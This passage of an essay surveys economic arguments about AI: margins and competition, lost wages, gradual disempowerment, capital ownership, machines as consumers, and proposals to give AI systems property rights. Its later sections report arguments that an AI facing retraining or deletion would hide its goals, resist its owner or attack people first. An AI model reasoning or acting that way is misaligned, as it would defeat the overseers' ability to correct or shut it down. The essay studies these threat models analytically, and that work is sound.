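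How long a developer can charge more than its running costs depends on how quickly others catch up. Goldstein and Salib say open-weight models match what the leaders had about six months earlier, while Epoch AI's estimate in May 2026 was four months. Suppose a model costs 1 billion dollars to train and loses its advantage once an open-weight model matches it. To recover the money, its developer must earn about 167 million dollars a month above running costs with a six-month lead, or 250 million with a four-month lead. Faster imitation is good for today's buyers, but it leaves less money to pay for the next model.

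Goldstein and Salib therefore don't want competition to remove all profit. They rely on work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who showed that innovation is greatest when companies face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from what they invent. For now, Goldstein and Salib recommend that governments not control AI prices or break up the leading companies. Barnett (2026) also sees little basis yet for antitrust action, because the big platforms compete with one another and with specialist companies.

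Frontier developers still charge far more than it costs to run their models. Anthropic's customers were paying between six and seven times the cost of serving them, based on a Tom's Hardware estimate of the company's margins, and much of the difference went to research and training. Developers do compete, but for now much of that competition consists of spending on better models. If the race to improve models slowed, those margins could become lower prices or higher profits, depending on how many capable rivals were left.

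### Three ways the argument could fail

Goldstein and Salib imagine a future in which competition keeps AI companies' profits low. By 2045, the world economy is about six times its present size, and four AI companies have together automated roughly 6% of it. Each takes in $10 trillion a year but keeps only 1% as profit, about the same margin as an American grocery store. That profit, $100 billion, is a smaller share of the world economy than Google earns today.

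Each company in this scenario also pays out 9.9 trillion dollars a year, mostly for energy and computing. If a few suppliers control the chips, a large part of that money could be their profit. In the bookkeeping example, 3 of the 6 dollars of computing went to the chip maker. If only one company could make the chips, it might charge 20 dollars instead. The running cost would then be 23 dollars, the customer would pay 83, and the surplus would fall from 84 dollars to 67, even though the developers were competing just as hard as before.

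This is why Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, look at the whole supply chain, parts of which they call monopolistic or oligopolistic. LPE Project's *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence* cites TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, as an example, and warns that a cloud company with its own models could favour them over a competitor's. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that open-weight models don't remove this dependence, because someone still has to run them on advanced chips, often in one of a few companies' data centres. Goldstein and Salib agree that chip markets look more concentrated than the market for models, but take no position on whether this will last, since AMD, Intel and Google are trying to take business from Nvidia.

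Customers may also find it hard to leave. Consumers who already use two or three chatbots can switch in a minute, but a company that has built its software around one model may need months. The R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* claims, without giving figures, that business users all complain about this. According to AI as Normal Technology's *Up the Stack*, developers are trying to create the conditions, including very high switching costs, that have let makers of business software keep gross margins of 75% or more for decades. Agents could make the problem worse, because an agent that has worked for a firm for years will know the firm's files and habits in a way that a cheaper rival does not.

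The third danger, which Goldstein and Salib do not discuss, is that a leading model might speed up its own maker's research. Suppose followers are six months behind when the leader's research becomes three times as fast, while theirs continues at the same pace. After a year, the leader would be two and a half years ahead, measured by the old pace of progress, and imitation would no longer hold prices down.

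But the followers may get the same help later. If their research also triples in speed once they reach the ability the leader had when its own research sped up, they will still be six months behind. However, the gap in ability will be three times as wide, so the leader will have more to sell that nobody else can offer during those six months. The leader could widen the gap further by keeping its best model for its own research, since rivals can't study or copy the answers of a model they can't use.

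### Low prices and lost wages

Even if competition works perfectly, a person needs an income to benefit from low prices. If prices fall by 90%, $4,000 will buy what $40,000 buys now, but someone who has lost their wage and has no other income still can't buy anything. Zvi makes this objection to the investor Garry Tan, who argued that open markets are better than redistribution. Zvi generally favours markets, but says that if labour income dropped to zero, people without enough capital would starve however good and cheap everything became.

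He adds that such people would also have no leverage. Workers can refuse to work and customers can refuse to buy, but people with nothing to sell and no money can do neither. Whatever they received would be charity from the state or private donors.

Some people already gain as users and lose as workers. Marciniak cites research finding that freelancers in occupations highly exposed to AI text and image tools lost both work and earnings after those tools appeared. Their clients could now get similar work from a machine. A freelancer with the average consumer surplus gains about 1,500 dollars a year from AI, but loses overall if their fees fall by more than that. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors say that their study is not a full account of welfare, and their total does not subtract such losses.

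When AI makes workers more productive, they may not receive the gain either. Marciniak describes a study of 5,172 customer-support workers who resolved 15% more issues per hour with AI assistance. Their employer could raise pay, serve more customers, or employ fewer people and keep the savings.

### Whether people will keep paying for human work

In Stratechery in January 2026, Ben Thompson gave one reason to expect wages to survive. Agriculture employed 81% of American workers in 1810 and about 1% two centuries later. Machines took over most of the farm work and food became much cheaper, but people found new jobs, many of which nobody could have imagined. Thompson's example is podcasting, which did not exist thirty years ago.

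Farm workers could move to factories and offices because the machines that replaced them couldn't do the new jobs. If AI can do new jobs as well as old ones, the precedent is much less reassuring. Thompson's other argument, that people will keep wanting things because other people made them, does not have this weakness. He expects an economy to persist around courtship and status, for instance, because people will prefer human partners and won't be able to impress them with perfect goods that any robot could make. He also expects AI art to make human art more valuable.

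As evidence, he notes that Sora, OpenAI's app for AI-made video, had fallen to 59th place in Apple's App Store, behind more than ten social apps where people mostly post their own material. This is weak evidence, since one app can fail for many reasons.

Thompson also accuses Trammell and Patel of a one-sided view of human nature. They worry that people will resent the very rich even when everyone has plenty. He replies that if people go on comparing themselves with others, they will also go on wanting things from one another, and that this will create work. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes that only envy will survive, but it leaves open how many people could make a living from that work. A popular podcaster can reach millions of listeners at almost no extra cost, so a small number of performers could satisfy much of the demand. Care, teaching and companionship would spread the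 income more widely, because one person can look after only a few others at a time.

### If AI remains an ordinary tool

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a different reason not to expect wages to disappear soon. Their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) compares AI to earlier general technologies such as electricity. They regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under their control. They expect it to change the economy over decades, because someone must first turn a new ability into a useful product, and organisations must then rearrange their work around that product.

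If they are right, the objection about lost wages is much weaker. Most people would still earn money to spend on cheaper services, and could still bargain by withholding their work. They would also have time to learn new tasks, many of which might be directing and checking AI systems.

The American surveys partly support them, but they also show that people have taken up AI tools much faster than they have reorganised their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research in which the share of adults using generative AI rose from 45% in August 2024 to 56% in November 2025. But in their own March 2026 survey, the median user said that AI supported only 10% of their work, and the other research put AI's share of all work hours between 1% and 7%.

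However, these figures measure what people do with AI and could miss much of what agents do alone. An agent that works unattended for a week adds almost nothing to anyone's hours of use. Arbel and colleagues argue that such systems are already more than tools. While carrying out a task, an agent makes many decisions that no person thinks of or reviews. It pursues the task as it understands it, and its aims come from a mixture of training, instructions and stored memories that nobody fully controls.

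Narayanan and Kapoor's position is consistent with some of this. An employer does not approve everything a contractor does, but still sets the job, inspects the result and can end the contract. But checking costs money. A firm that reviewed every step would keep control of the work but lose most of the savings from using the agent, and a competitor that reviewed less could charge lower prices.

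## The view that control will pass to AI systems while people keep the title

A firm that stops checking its AI agent's work still owns the agent and collects the profit. If most firms did this for long enough, people could make very few decisions while still owning nearly everything. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give the fullest account of how this might happen in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that ordinary improvements in AI would be enough, without any conspiracy among the systems.

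### How people could lose their hold on markets

The argument begins with the claim that markets supply what people want today because companies need people both to make things and to buy them. American consumer spending equals around 70% of national output, and workers receive about 60% of national income. Someone can reliably get a cup of coffee because farmers, hauliers and baristas want the money, and the buyer has money mainly because she does useful work too.

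People sometimes steer the economy on purpose, by boycotting a company, going on strike or avoiding jobs in an industry they dislike. Kulveit and colleagues think people's unplanned influence matters more. Every choice of a job or a brand of coffee affects what companies produce, and nobody has ever seen an economy without this influence. AI could weaken this influence by taking over people's work, which would leave them with less to spend. AI systems could also choose suppliers, investments, new staff and household purchases in people's place.

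People would not lose control just because they lost their wages. About 40% of American income already goes to owners of capital, and if dividends replaced wages, consumers could keep buying most of what the economy makes. This would depend on how many people owned shares or received some of the revenue from taxing those shares. Handing over decisions to AI systems is a separate problem, because even rich people could do it.

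Firms may hand over decisions to AI systems even when their owners would rather not. A system might choose investments and suppliers faster and better than any manager. A firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing, while a human expert needs years of training. Firms that employ people must also pay minimum wages and social security contributions, and few such rules apply to machines.

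People may also stop learning jobs that they expect machines to take over, which would leave fewer of them able to check the machines. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (Yang, Mudireddy and colleagues, 2026) models a firm with this problem. Its senior staff, working with AI, produce 30 units of value per period whether or not the firm has any juniors. Juniors cost 3 units per period and add nothing. But in each period there is a 7% chance that the seniors leave, and the firm cannot hire trained replacements. Its best policy is to employ juniors anyway and have them work without AI, so that they learn faster. A firm that looked only at this year's profit would not employ them. The model leaves out another reason for real firms to train too few people, which is that rivals can hire them away afterwards.

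All of this could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. For example, the owners of ten competing firms might all want people to review their agents' decisions. But if review adds 5% to prices, an owner who keeps the reviewers will lose customers to one who doesn't, so all ten let them go. The agents still obey their owners, and any owner could bring the reviewers back, but would lose customers by doing so. This is why Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough.

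A law that required review at all ten firms would solve the problem. The argument therefore also depends on governments losing the will or ability to pass such laws. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen because AI companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture.

They describe two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through dividends or government payments but direct less and less of the economy. Official figures might show a boom even though almost all activity serves the AI systems' own operations, such as building more computing infrastructure. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities, because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop producing for customers with so little money.

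*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume AI keeps improving without interruption while people lose influence. This is a fair point, because falling wages could reduce the sales that pay for new AI. But weak demand might not stop the process in time. Yang and colleagues cite a model by Falk and Tsoukalas in which automation eliminates jobs and reduces what consumers can buy, but competition still pushes firms to automate past the point where it makes society worse off.

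The warning might also come late. In his lecture *The economics of transformative AI*, Korinek described a simulation in which wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, and then collapse. If something like this happened, workers' pay would rise for most of the transition, so they would have little reason to demand limits on AI until they had almost no bargaining power left.

### Landowners and industrialists

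People who no longer had work could still live off capital they owned, but Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment* argues that this would not keep them in charge. It compares them with the landed aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which owned most of the capital and controlled politics. Within 100 to 200 years the aristocrats had lost most of their relative power, in many countries without violence, even though the new factories and railways needed huge investments.

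Part of the reason, in Millidge's view, is that the most valuable assets changed. Farmland had been the main form of capital for centuries, and its owners knew little about factories. Today's investors might be equally slow to see which new assets matter, perhaps computing power or the AI systems themselves. Spreading money across every existing business would not have helped the aristocrats much, because most of the growth came from new firms. Many industrialists began with a small loan and paid for each new factory out of the profits of the last, so outsiders never had a chance to invest. Spreading money this way would not fully work now either, since nobody can buy a share in every start-up.

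Owners also find it hard to take all the gains from a business they don't understand. A landlord knew roughly what a field would yield and could set the rent to take nearly everything the tenant didn't need to live on, but he didn't know what a factory would earn. If he let a site for 100 pounds a year to a manufacturer who could have paid 1,000, the manufacturer kept the other 900 and could build another factory with it. Millidge expects independent AI agents to build up their own capital in the same way.

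Millidge says that the original owners' share of wealth would shrink over time even if only a little passed to newcomers in each round of growth. If 1% passed to newcomers each round, the original owners would have only half after 69 rounds. He thinks the real figure is probably more than half of the value created. At exactly half, the original owners would have less than 1% after seven rounds.

This arithmetic assumes that people recover none of the wealth that passes to AI systems. If people recovered 1% of the AI systems' wealth in each round, through taxes or sales, the human share would settle at half instead of falling toward zero. If they recovered 4%, it would settle at 80%.

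A more basic weakness of the comparison is that people own AI systems and collect what they earn, while no landowner owned an industrialist. One commenter on Millidge's post asked readers to imagine an Industrial Revolution in which aristocrats held some share of the capital, and the same share of industrialists and workers devoted themselves to making aristocrats richer. Those aristocrats might well have kept their position.

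Millidge's conclusion therefore requires AI systems that gain wealth for their own goals. He sees little economic incentive to build such systems, and expects them to come from mistakes, hostile people or a slow increase in autonomy. He would use regulation to prevent this for as long as possible, for example by requiring a person to approve important decisions. Another commenter replied that firms will want agents that can pursue long-term goals, because these agents are worth more, as employees with that ability are. That is probably true, but a good employee who pursues long-term goals can still be working towards the employer's goals.

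Millidge does not expect most people to become poor, and thinks they could live far better than today even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Similarly, a rich person of little importance today may live better than a powerful lord did centuries ago. He also thinks people's political power would outlast their economic power, and that the transition could take many decades or even centuries.

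### When a small fortune overtakes a large one

How long it would take depends mainly on the difference in growth rates. Suppose people hold 99% of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 5% a year. AI-run ventures in which no person has a stake hold the other 1%, and their holdings grow by 25% a year. Total wealth starts at 100.

| Year | People's wealth | Ventures' wealth | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|
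| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 10 | 161 | 9 | 95% |
| 20 | 263 | 87 | 75% |
| 30 | 428 | 808 | 35% |
| 40 | 697 | 7,523 | 8% |

If people start with 99% of wealth and AI systems with 1%, and people's wealth grows 5% a year while the AI systems' wealth grows 25%, the two are equal after ln(99) / ln(1.25/1.05) years, or about 26. By then people are more than three and a half times as rich as when they started. Little seems to change in the first decade, when people's share falls by less than five percentage points.

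The ventures must keep growing at 25% even after they make up most of the economy. By year 40, total wealth would be growing by about 23% a year. It has never grown that fast before, though it might if robots could build more robots.

The result disappears if people can buy newly issued shares in the ventures and earn 25% on them. If they moved all their money, everyone's wealth would grow at the same rate and people would own 99% forever. If they moved only a tenth of it, they would have 9.9 growing at 25% alongside the ventures' own 1, and their share would never fall below 90%. *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument by the blogger No Set Gauge that makes a similar assumption, that everyone has an equally good AI investment adviser. In that case, everyone earns the same return, and today's division of wealth becomes permanent.

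However, people must be able to invest early. Suppose everyone knows that the ventures will grow at 25% for 20 years and at 5% after that. Investors who are content with 5% would then pay about 33 for assets that cost 1 to build. The ventures would collect the whole gain on the day of the sale, and their share of wealth would jump from 1% to about 25%, the same share the table shows after 20 years. People who bought at that price would keep their reduced share of wealth but wouldn't regain what they had lost.

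Most savers cannot invest in private AI companies, as Trammell points out, so the wealthiest people may invest early while the rest do not. People as a whole might then keep their share of the world's wealth even as most individuals' shares shrink.

Owning shares protects investors' title to a company better than their control over it. Millidge notes that a company's managers know far more about it than its investors do, and care more about it than someone who owns a little of a thousand companies. Investors can usually prevent only the worst abuses. They would have even less power over AI managers that think faster than investors do and coordinate easily with one another.

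People could own every share of a company whose AI managers reinvest all its profits. At a return of 25% a year, each dollar invested would grow to about $7,500 after 40 years. The shareholders would be rich if they could make the managers pay out some of that money. But if nobody understood the business well enough to object, and anyone who bought the shares would face the same managers, the managers would decide how the money was spent even though the shareholders owned it. Other AI systems could restore the shareholders' control by auditing the managers, provided they were as capable as the managers and stayed loyal to the shareholders.

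### Machines as customers

If machines count as consumers, the managers' spending need not benefit any person. The model that Korinek (2018) presented in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* builds on his proposal to treat humans and machines alike. Production takes the form

Y = F(A^h L^h, A^m L^m, T)

where Y is output, L^h and L^m are the labour of humans and machines, A^h and A^m are their productivity, and T is something nobody can make more of, such as land. Humans absorb part of the output and machines absorb the rest. Each group uses what it absorbs to maintain, improve or multiply itself.

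Korinek then asks how many humans and machines an economy could support in the long run. If machines are productive enough, adding more of them lets the economy support more people too. Otherwise, each machine uses up resources that could have supported people.

Which of these outcomes an economy reaches depends on who controls the resources. Machines could gain purchasing power legally by starting with some wealth, being more productive or saving more patiently. They could also gain resources outside the market by outwitting people or using force. A computer virus already does this on a small scale by using other people's computers, though it owns nothing and isn't conscious. The model shows that an economy run by machines for machines is possible, but doesn't estimate how likely it is.

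Korinek has suggested that the process may already have begun. He cited the rising cost of programmers and of land in Silicon Valley, and according to the Darden School of Business he regards firms such as Google and Facebook as the most tangible AI agents so far. Tech companies spent 20 billion dollars on server farms in 2018. These facts fit his framework, but they fit the ordinary account equally well, because Google's shareholders pay for server farms expecting to make money from them.

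His factor T explains how people could become poorer in absolute terms while their wealth grew. In the overtaking example, if energy is in fixed supply and people and ventures spend the same fraction of their wealth on it, people's share of the energy equals their share of wealth. It therefore falls from 99% to 8% in 40 years. People have seven times as much money as before but can buy less than a tenth as much energy, because the ventures have driven up the price. Energy supply would have to grow about twelvefold for people to keep what they had. That may be achievable, and Korinek says in his lecture that economies can partly get around such shortages by finding ways to use less.

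In 2018 he proposed three policies: a guaranteed subsistence income, some property that only humans may hold, and efforts to steer technology in a better direction. The second would help directly with scarce resources. If only humans could own land, for example, AI systems could not outbid them for it.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) consider how to tax autonomous AI systems once they produce most of the value and absorb a growing share of it. At that point, taxing what people consume might no longer raise enough revenue. They compare taxing AI systems to harvesting a forest or a fishery, where taking more now leaves less to grow. For example, if AI systems hold 100 units of wealth that grow by 25% a year, a government could take a fifth of the total each year and receive 25 units indefinitely. If it took only a tenth, it would receive 12.5 units in the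 first year but more than 25 a year from the seventh year. Korinek and Lockwood therefore find that the best rate depends on how much people discount the future. The tax also requires a government that can still make AI systems pay it.

Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Ely and Szentes (2023) in which machines can produce either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves unusually fast. If nobody can reliably tell them apart from the others, prices no longer direct resources to where they benefit people most.

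Yang and colleagues set up a simpler economy with two people, here called Ann and Ben, and one AI. There is a single unit of money, and whoever has it spends it each turn. The table shows how much satisfaction each buyer gets from a purchase.

| Buyer | From the AI | From a person |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 100 | 5 |
| Ben | 80 | 100 |
| The AI | 1,000 | 30 |

The AI does best by always paying itself. If Ann buys from it, she gets 100 once, and neither she nor Ben ever sees the money again. If she buys from Ben, she gets only 5, but Ben spends the money on her services and she can spend it again two turns later. Let g be the value of a purchase one turn from now compared with the same purchase today. Trading with Ben is then worth

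5 + 5g² + 5g⁴ + … = 5 / (1 − g²)

to her, which is more than 100 if g is above about 0.975. If Ann is that patient, she and Ben trade only with each other and the AI sells nothing. In this equilibrium, people avoid the drain on their money by refusing the better service.

If Ann is slightly less patient, with g at 0.95, trading with Ben is worth only about 51, so she buys from the AI. Ben then loses his income too, however patient he is, because Ann was his only customer.

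The outcome also depends on there being only two people, since Ann's money comes straight back to her. Suppose instead that 1,000 people each have one unit of money and trade with one another on Ann's terms. Someone who buys from the AI gains 95 units of satisfaction at once. Because her money leaves the group, the group makes one fewer purchase in every later turn, but she bears only a thousandth of that loss. Even with g at 0.99, her share is about half a unit of satisfaction. Nearly everyone would buy from the AI, and the group would run out of money. The ten firms that dropped their reviewers had the same incentive.

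These results depend on strong assumptions: the AI needs nothing from people, people own no part of it, and nobody can create more money. If the AI had to buy electricity from a company with human shareholders, some of the money would return to people. If Ann owned the AI, the money it paid itself would be hers.

The model also makes satisfaction depend on having money even when an agent serves only itself. *Artificial Superintelligence May be Useless* (Cai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption and concludes that two agents will trade only if each at least doubles its satisfaction per dollar. An agent that buys only from itself, while the other still buys from it, ends up with all the money. If they buy everything from each other, each holds half of it on average, so a purchase from the other must be worth at least twice as much as a purchase from itself. In practice, people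 and countries trade for much smaller gains. Paying yourself more does not increase what you can make, because time, energy and materials set the limit. So these models are a poor guide to when people should refuse to use AI. They are more useful for showing that an AI economy would need a full chain of production in which no person owns or sells anything before it could cut people out.

### Whether human property would last

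So far, people have kept what they own. Ben Thompson and Zvi doubt that the law would still protect their property once AI systems became the most capable actors in the economy. A commenter on Millidge's post adds that powerful AI systems would have little reason to preserve a law that gives them no property.

People might change the law to take some of the owners' wealth long before any AI system tried to. The same commenter expects most people to think the distribution of wealth grossly unfair and to try to alter it. *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026) quotes Thompson on this point to support a hopeful prediction that governments will redistribute wealth along the way unless the change comes overnight.

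The economist Robin Hanson and others argue that AI systems would have their own reasons to keep property secure. AI systems that trade, lend and invest with one another need to know that nobody will seize what they have earned. If they took people's property because people were weak, every AI system would learn that it could lose its own property if it became weak. Since the strongest system this year may be obsolete next year, it would be safer to leave the existing rules alone. Seizing people's property would also become less tempting as their share of wealth fell. If people held 8% of the world's wealth, as they do after 40 years in the overtaking example, seizing it would make AI systems only about 9% richer and put their own 92% at risk.

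Pensioners own a great deal and do little paid work, yet workers rarely try to take their savings. This is encouraging, but pensioners can vote, and workers expect to be old themselves. An AI system might expect to become obsolete, but it will never become human, so it could support a rule that protected obsolete AI systems without protecting people.

People in power have sometimes valued secure property and still excluded others from it. The French revolutionaries declared property a sacred and inviolable right in 1789, then confiscated the lands of the Church and of nobles who fled abroad. European settlers in North America enforced land titles among themselves while taking land from Native Americans.

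Both sides also cite the European aristocracy. One commenter on Millidge's post said that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Others mentioned the French royal family, the Ottoman caliphate and the Qing dynasty, and listed conquest, land reform, communism, fascism and democracy as the typical results of industrialisation. Another thought that Britain's surviving peers were a misleading sample. There were only 168 English and 154 Scottish peers in 1707, while all of Europe had 3 to 4 million nobles later that century, about 2% of the population. Few of those nobles' descendants can live on rents from land.

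These are rough figures from an online discussion, but they suggest that how the change happens matters a great deal. British landowners lost their dominance slowly, to industrialists who held property under the same laws and wanted the courts to protect it. The industrialists would have endangered their own property by attacking the landowners' titles. People might have similar protection if they and AI systems relied on the same companies, contracts and courts. They would have much less if AI systems did most of their business with one another under separate rules, because cancelling human claims would then leave the AI systems' claims intact.

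Owners also need someone to enforce their property rights. One of Millidge's commenters argued that the most dangerous AI systems will probably belong to armies and police forces, which exist to defend the current order. That would help owners only as long as those systems obeyed people who respected the law.

Hanson's argument also requires that AI systems have property to lose. At present they have none, so they have no stake of their own in keeping property secure. Anyone who hopes AI systems will respect human property for this reason therefore has a motive to let them own some.

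## The view that AI systems will, or should, own property themselves

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by the law professor Salib and the philosopher Goldstein, proposes letting capable AI systems own property, make contracts and sue people who harm them. The aim is to protect humans. The argument depends only on whether an AI pursues goals and responds to incentives, not on whether it is conscious or deserves anything.

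### Why both sides would attack

The AI in this argument can plan, is roughly as capable as a human being, and has goals that differ somewhat from what people want. It might win or lose a fight with people. Under current law it belongs to the company that made it. If its goals overlap with the company's by 40%, the company would rather have a system whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts would back the company's decision to switch. The AI therefore expects its owner to delete or retrain it, and either would stop it from pursuing its goals. If it resisted only its owner, the government would soon step in, so it has reason to disable everyone who might intervene, and people who foresee this have reason to attack it first.

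Salib and Goldstein model this as a two-player game. Each player can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone. The payoffs are illustrative.

| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| The AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| The AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If people leave the AI alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. If people attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. Attacking is better for it in both cases, and the same is true for people. So both attack and get 1,000 each, though each would have got 3,000 if both had held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A treaty would not help, because each side would gain by breaking it, and no court would be left to punish a successful attack.

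A law against deleting or mistreating AIs could keep the peace, but only within a narrow range of payoffs. Suppose it left an obedient AI with 1,500 and people with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight for 1,000, and people would rather use the AI than leave it alone and get 3,000. The AI must get more than 1,000 and people more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no division would work. Any gain for the AI also leaves people with less, so the AI would have reason to doubt that they would keep such a law for long.

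### How trade changes the game

Buyers and sellers face a small version of the same problem. A buyer does best by taking the goods without paying, and a seller by taking the money without delivering. Contract law solves this by making whoever cheats pay damages. Salib and Goldstein think it could also solve the problem between people and AIs, provided the deals are small enough for a court to enforce. For example, an AI that wanted computing power for its own purposes might design a vaccine in exchange for time on a company's servers.

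Today an owner could promise to pay an AI and then break the promise, because the AI has no legal claim. To enforce the promise, the AI would need the right to make contracts. It would also need the right to own property, or anyone could take the payment away, and the right to sue over harm, or people could get its work cheaply by threatening to destroy it.

In the model, each honoured deal gives each side 3. An attack can win a side up to 5,000, but it ends all trade. If the sides keep trading, each has 5,001 after 1,667 deals, more than an attack could have won.

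This sum gives a deal in the distant future the same weight as a deal today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just mean more deals were needed, but that is true only if the discount is small. If each deal is worth d times as much as the one before, endless trade is worth 3 / (1 − d), which is above 5,000 only if d is above 0.9994. With one deal a day, each side would have to value next year's trade at more than 80% of this year's. An AI that saw a one-in-four chance each year of losing all its customers to a newer system would do better to attack. Peace depends on how large a year's trade is compared with the prize from attacking, so thousands of deals a day would make it much easier to sustain.

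The prize for attacking could also grow. In the model, an attacker ends up with 5,000 no matter how long the two sides have traded, but a richer trading partner has more to seize. Suppose future trade is worth 7,500 to each side, and an attacker could also seize a third of everything the other side had earned. After 2,500 deals, the loot would raise the prize to 7,500, equal to the value of future trade. Peace would then require the value of trade to grow along with wealth, or war to be so destructive that it left little to seize.

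Each side must also trust the other. If trade is worth 10,000 to each, it is the better choice as long as the chance that the other side will attack is below 83%. If trade is worth 6,000, the chance must be below 50%, and at 5,001 almost any doubt makes attacking the better choice. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant rights early, while people could still take all of an AI's work for nothing, because giving up something valuable is more convincing than making a promise. They would not give AIs every right that people have, because they think that rights to copy themselves, improve their own abilities or keep their activities private would make people less safe.

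They cite research on human conflicts as evidence that trade promotes peace. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less violence between the two groups today. In a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies finding the opposite. But this evidence comes from conflicts in which neither side could rapidly increase its numbers or do without the other's labour.

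### Unfree workers and economic growth

*AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, by the same two authors, argues that letting AI systems own property would also make people richer. The Windfall Trust, a non-profit that works on sharing the wealth from AI, published the piece, which is a short version of a second academic article. It compares AI systems under current law to serfs and slaves. Economists estimate that the end of serfdom raised Russia's industrial output by 39% to 86% and its total output by almost 18%. Energy workers in East Germany's planned economy were less than half as productive as those in West Germany.

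A worker who cannot keep anything has little reason to work harder or invent something. Unfree workers also cannot move to the job where their work would be worth most. OpenAI, for example, would be unlikely to let its best model do research for Anthropic, even if that research were very valuable. Without wages, there are also no price signals to show where an AI's work is most valuable. And an AI that owns nothing cannot pay damages, so the law can influence it only through its owner.

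The point about rival companies is a good one, but the others apply less easily to AI. Developers already sell their models' work to anyone who pays, so prices guide most of it. Unlike a serf's landlord, developers shape an AI's wants along with its skills, and may be able to train it to work hard without pay. The reply in the Windfall Trust post is that current models already adjust their work to suit their own goals, and that surveillance and threats are a poor substitute for pay.

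The paper accepts that AIs would use up resources that people could have had. In its example, AIs consume half of everything, so people come out ahead only once the economy is more than twice as large as it would otherwise have been. That would take about 37 years if AI rights raised growth from 5% to 7% a year, and about 146 years if they raised it only to 5.5%. People would have less in the meantime, and if their share kept shrinking by 2% a year after the initial halving, they would not catch up even with 7% growth. To address inequality, the paper proposes taxing large fortunes, whether people or AIs own them.

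### A peaceful loss of power

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, accepts much of the safety argument and adds a moral one. An AI with no lawful way to pursue its goals has a reason to hide them, because an owner who discovers them will retrain it. If it could own property and trade, it could state its goals openly and bargain. Barnett thinks little would be lost if AIs turned out to be loyal, since a loyal AI could give its earnings to the people it served.

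Barnett's moral argument compares AIs to children. People let children grow up, take on the freedoms of adults and perhaps become powerful, and he sees no good reason to refuse the same to an AI with an equally sophisticated mind just because it runs on chips. He leans towards the view that what matters is having meaningful preferences, and he expects advanced AIs to have them. He would still extend freedoms gradually, because people have little experience of how such systems behave. Even if he is right about chips, one can doubt the comparison, because a child takes nearly twenty years to raise and cannot rapidly copy itself as an AI might.

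Like Millidge, Barnett thinks people could live well even if their share of wealth and power fell very low. He borrows the comparison with the landed aristocracy but stresses that some aristocrats prospered by investing in industry. People could live on what they already own while AIs earned and saved money and came to make most of the important decisions. He would not call the change peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth or made the planet too hot for humans. His view therefore depends on people keeping their property and on AIs earning more than they cost to run. One critic doubted that AIs would earn that much. The aristocrats' rivals rose by earning money from their work, the critic argued, but AIs would probably earn only enough to keep themselves running, while people would start with all the wealth.

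### What an AI would keep

Suppose an AI does work worth 50 dollars an hour to its customers and costs 2 dollars an hour to run. If only one copy existed, it could charge nearly 50 dollars an hour, keep about 48, and save about 420,000 dollars in a year of continuous work. But if anyone can start another copy, the copies will undercut one another, as rival developers did in the bookkeeping example, until the price barely covers the running cost. Each copy then pays its own running costs and saves nothing, even if the law lets it own property.

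If there is enough computing power for all the copies anyone wants to run, customers get the other 48 dollars. If computing power is scarce, the copies bid against one another for it. An AI that can earn 50 dollars an hour would rather pay 49 for an hour on a server than not run, so the rent rises towards 50 and most of the 48 goes to the owners of the servers.

Barnett sees nothing wrong with AIs earning only enough to keep running. He expects them to earn more at first, while labour is scarce compared with capital, and perhaps for longer if regulation makes new AIs expensive to create. A ban on unsupervised copying, which Salib and Goldstein favour for safety, would do this, protecting the wages of existing AIs. Copies might also agree not to undercut one another, which would be easier for them than for human workers if they all shared the same goals.

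An AI that had saved 420,000 dollars before the other copies arrived could buy shares or servers. At a return of 10%, it would receive 42,000 dollars a year, against running costs of about 17,500. It would keep getting richer after its wage had fallen to 2 dollars, but from owning capital rather than from working.

Low wages would weaken two other arguments for AI rights. The first responds to the objection that companies would stop building AIs they could not own. The Windfall Trust post suggests giving developers a share of what their AIs earn, but a tenth of an AI's earnings after costs would bring its developer 4.80 dollars an hour at first and eventually nothing. The second argument, the peace model, relies on AIs gaining from trade. If competition cut an AI's gain per deal from 3 to 0.1, trading would become better for it than attacking only after more than 50,000 deals, instead of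 1,667. An AI has a stake in peace only if it can keep part of what it earns or benefits from the deal in some other way.

### What people could still sell

People also need something to sell. They could sell land, chips and power stations, but only once. After that, Salib and Goldstein acknowledge, their scheme works only if AIs still want human labour. They think this demand could last long after AIs are better at every task because of comparative advantage, the principle that hiring someone slower can be worthwhile if your own time has a better use.

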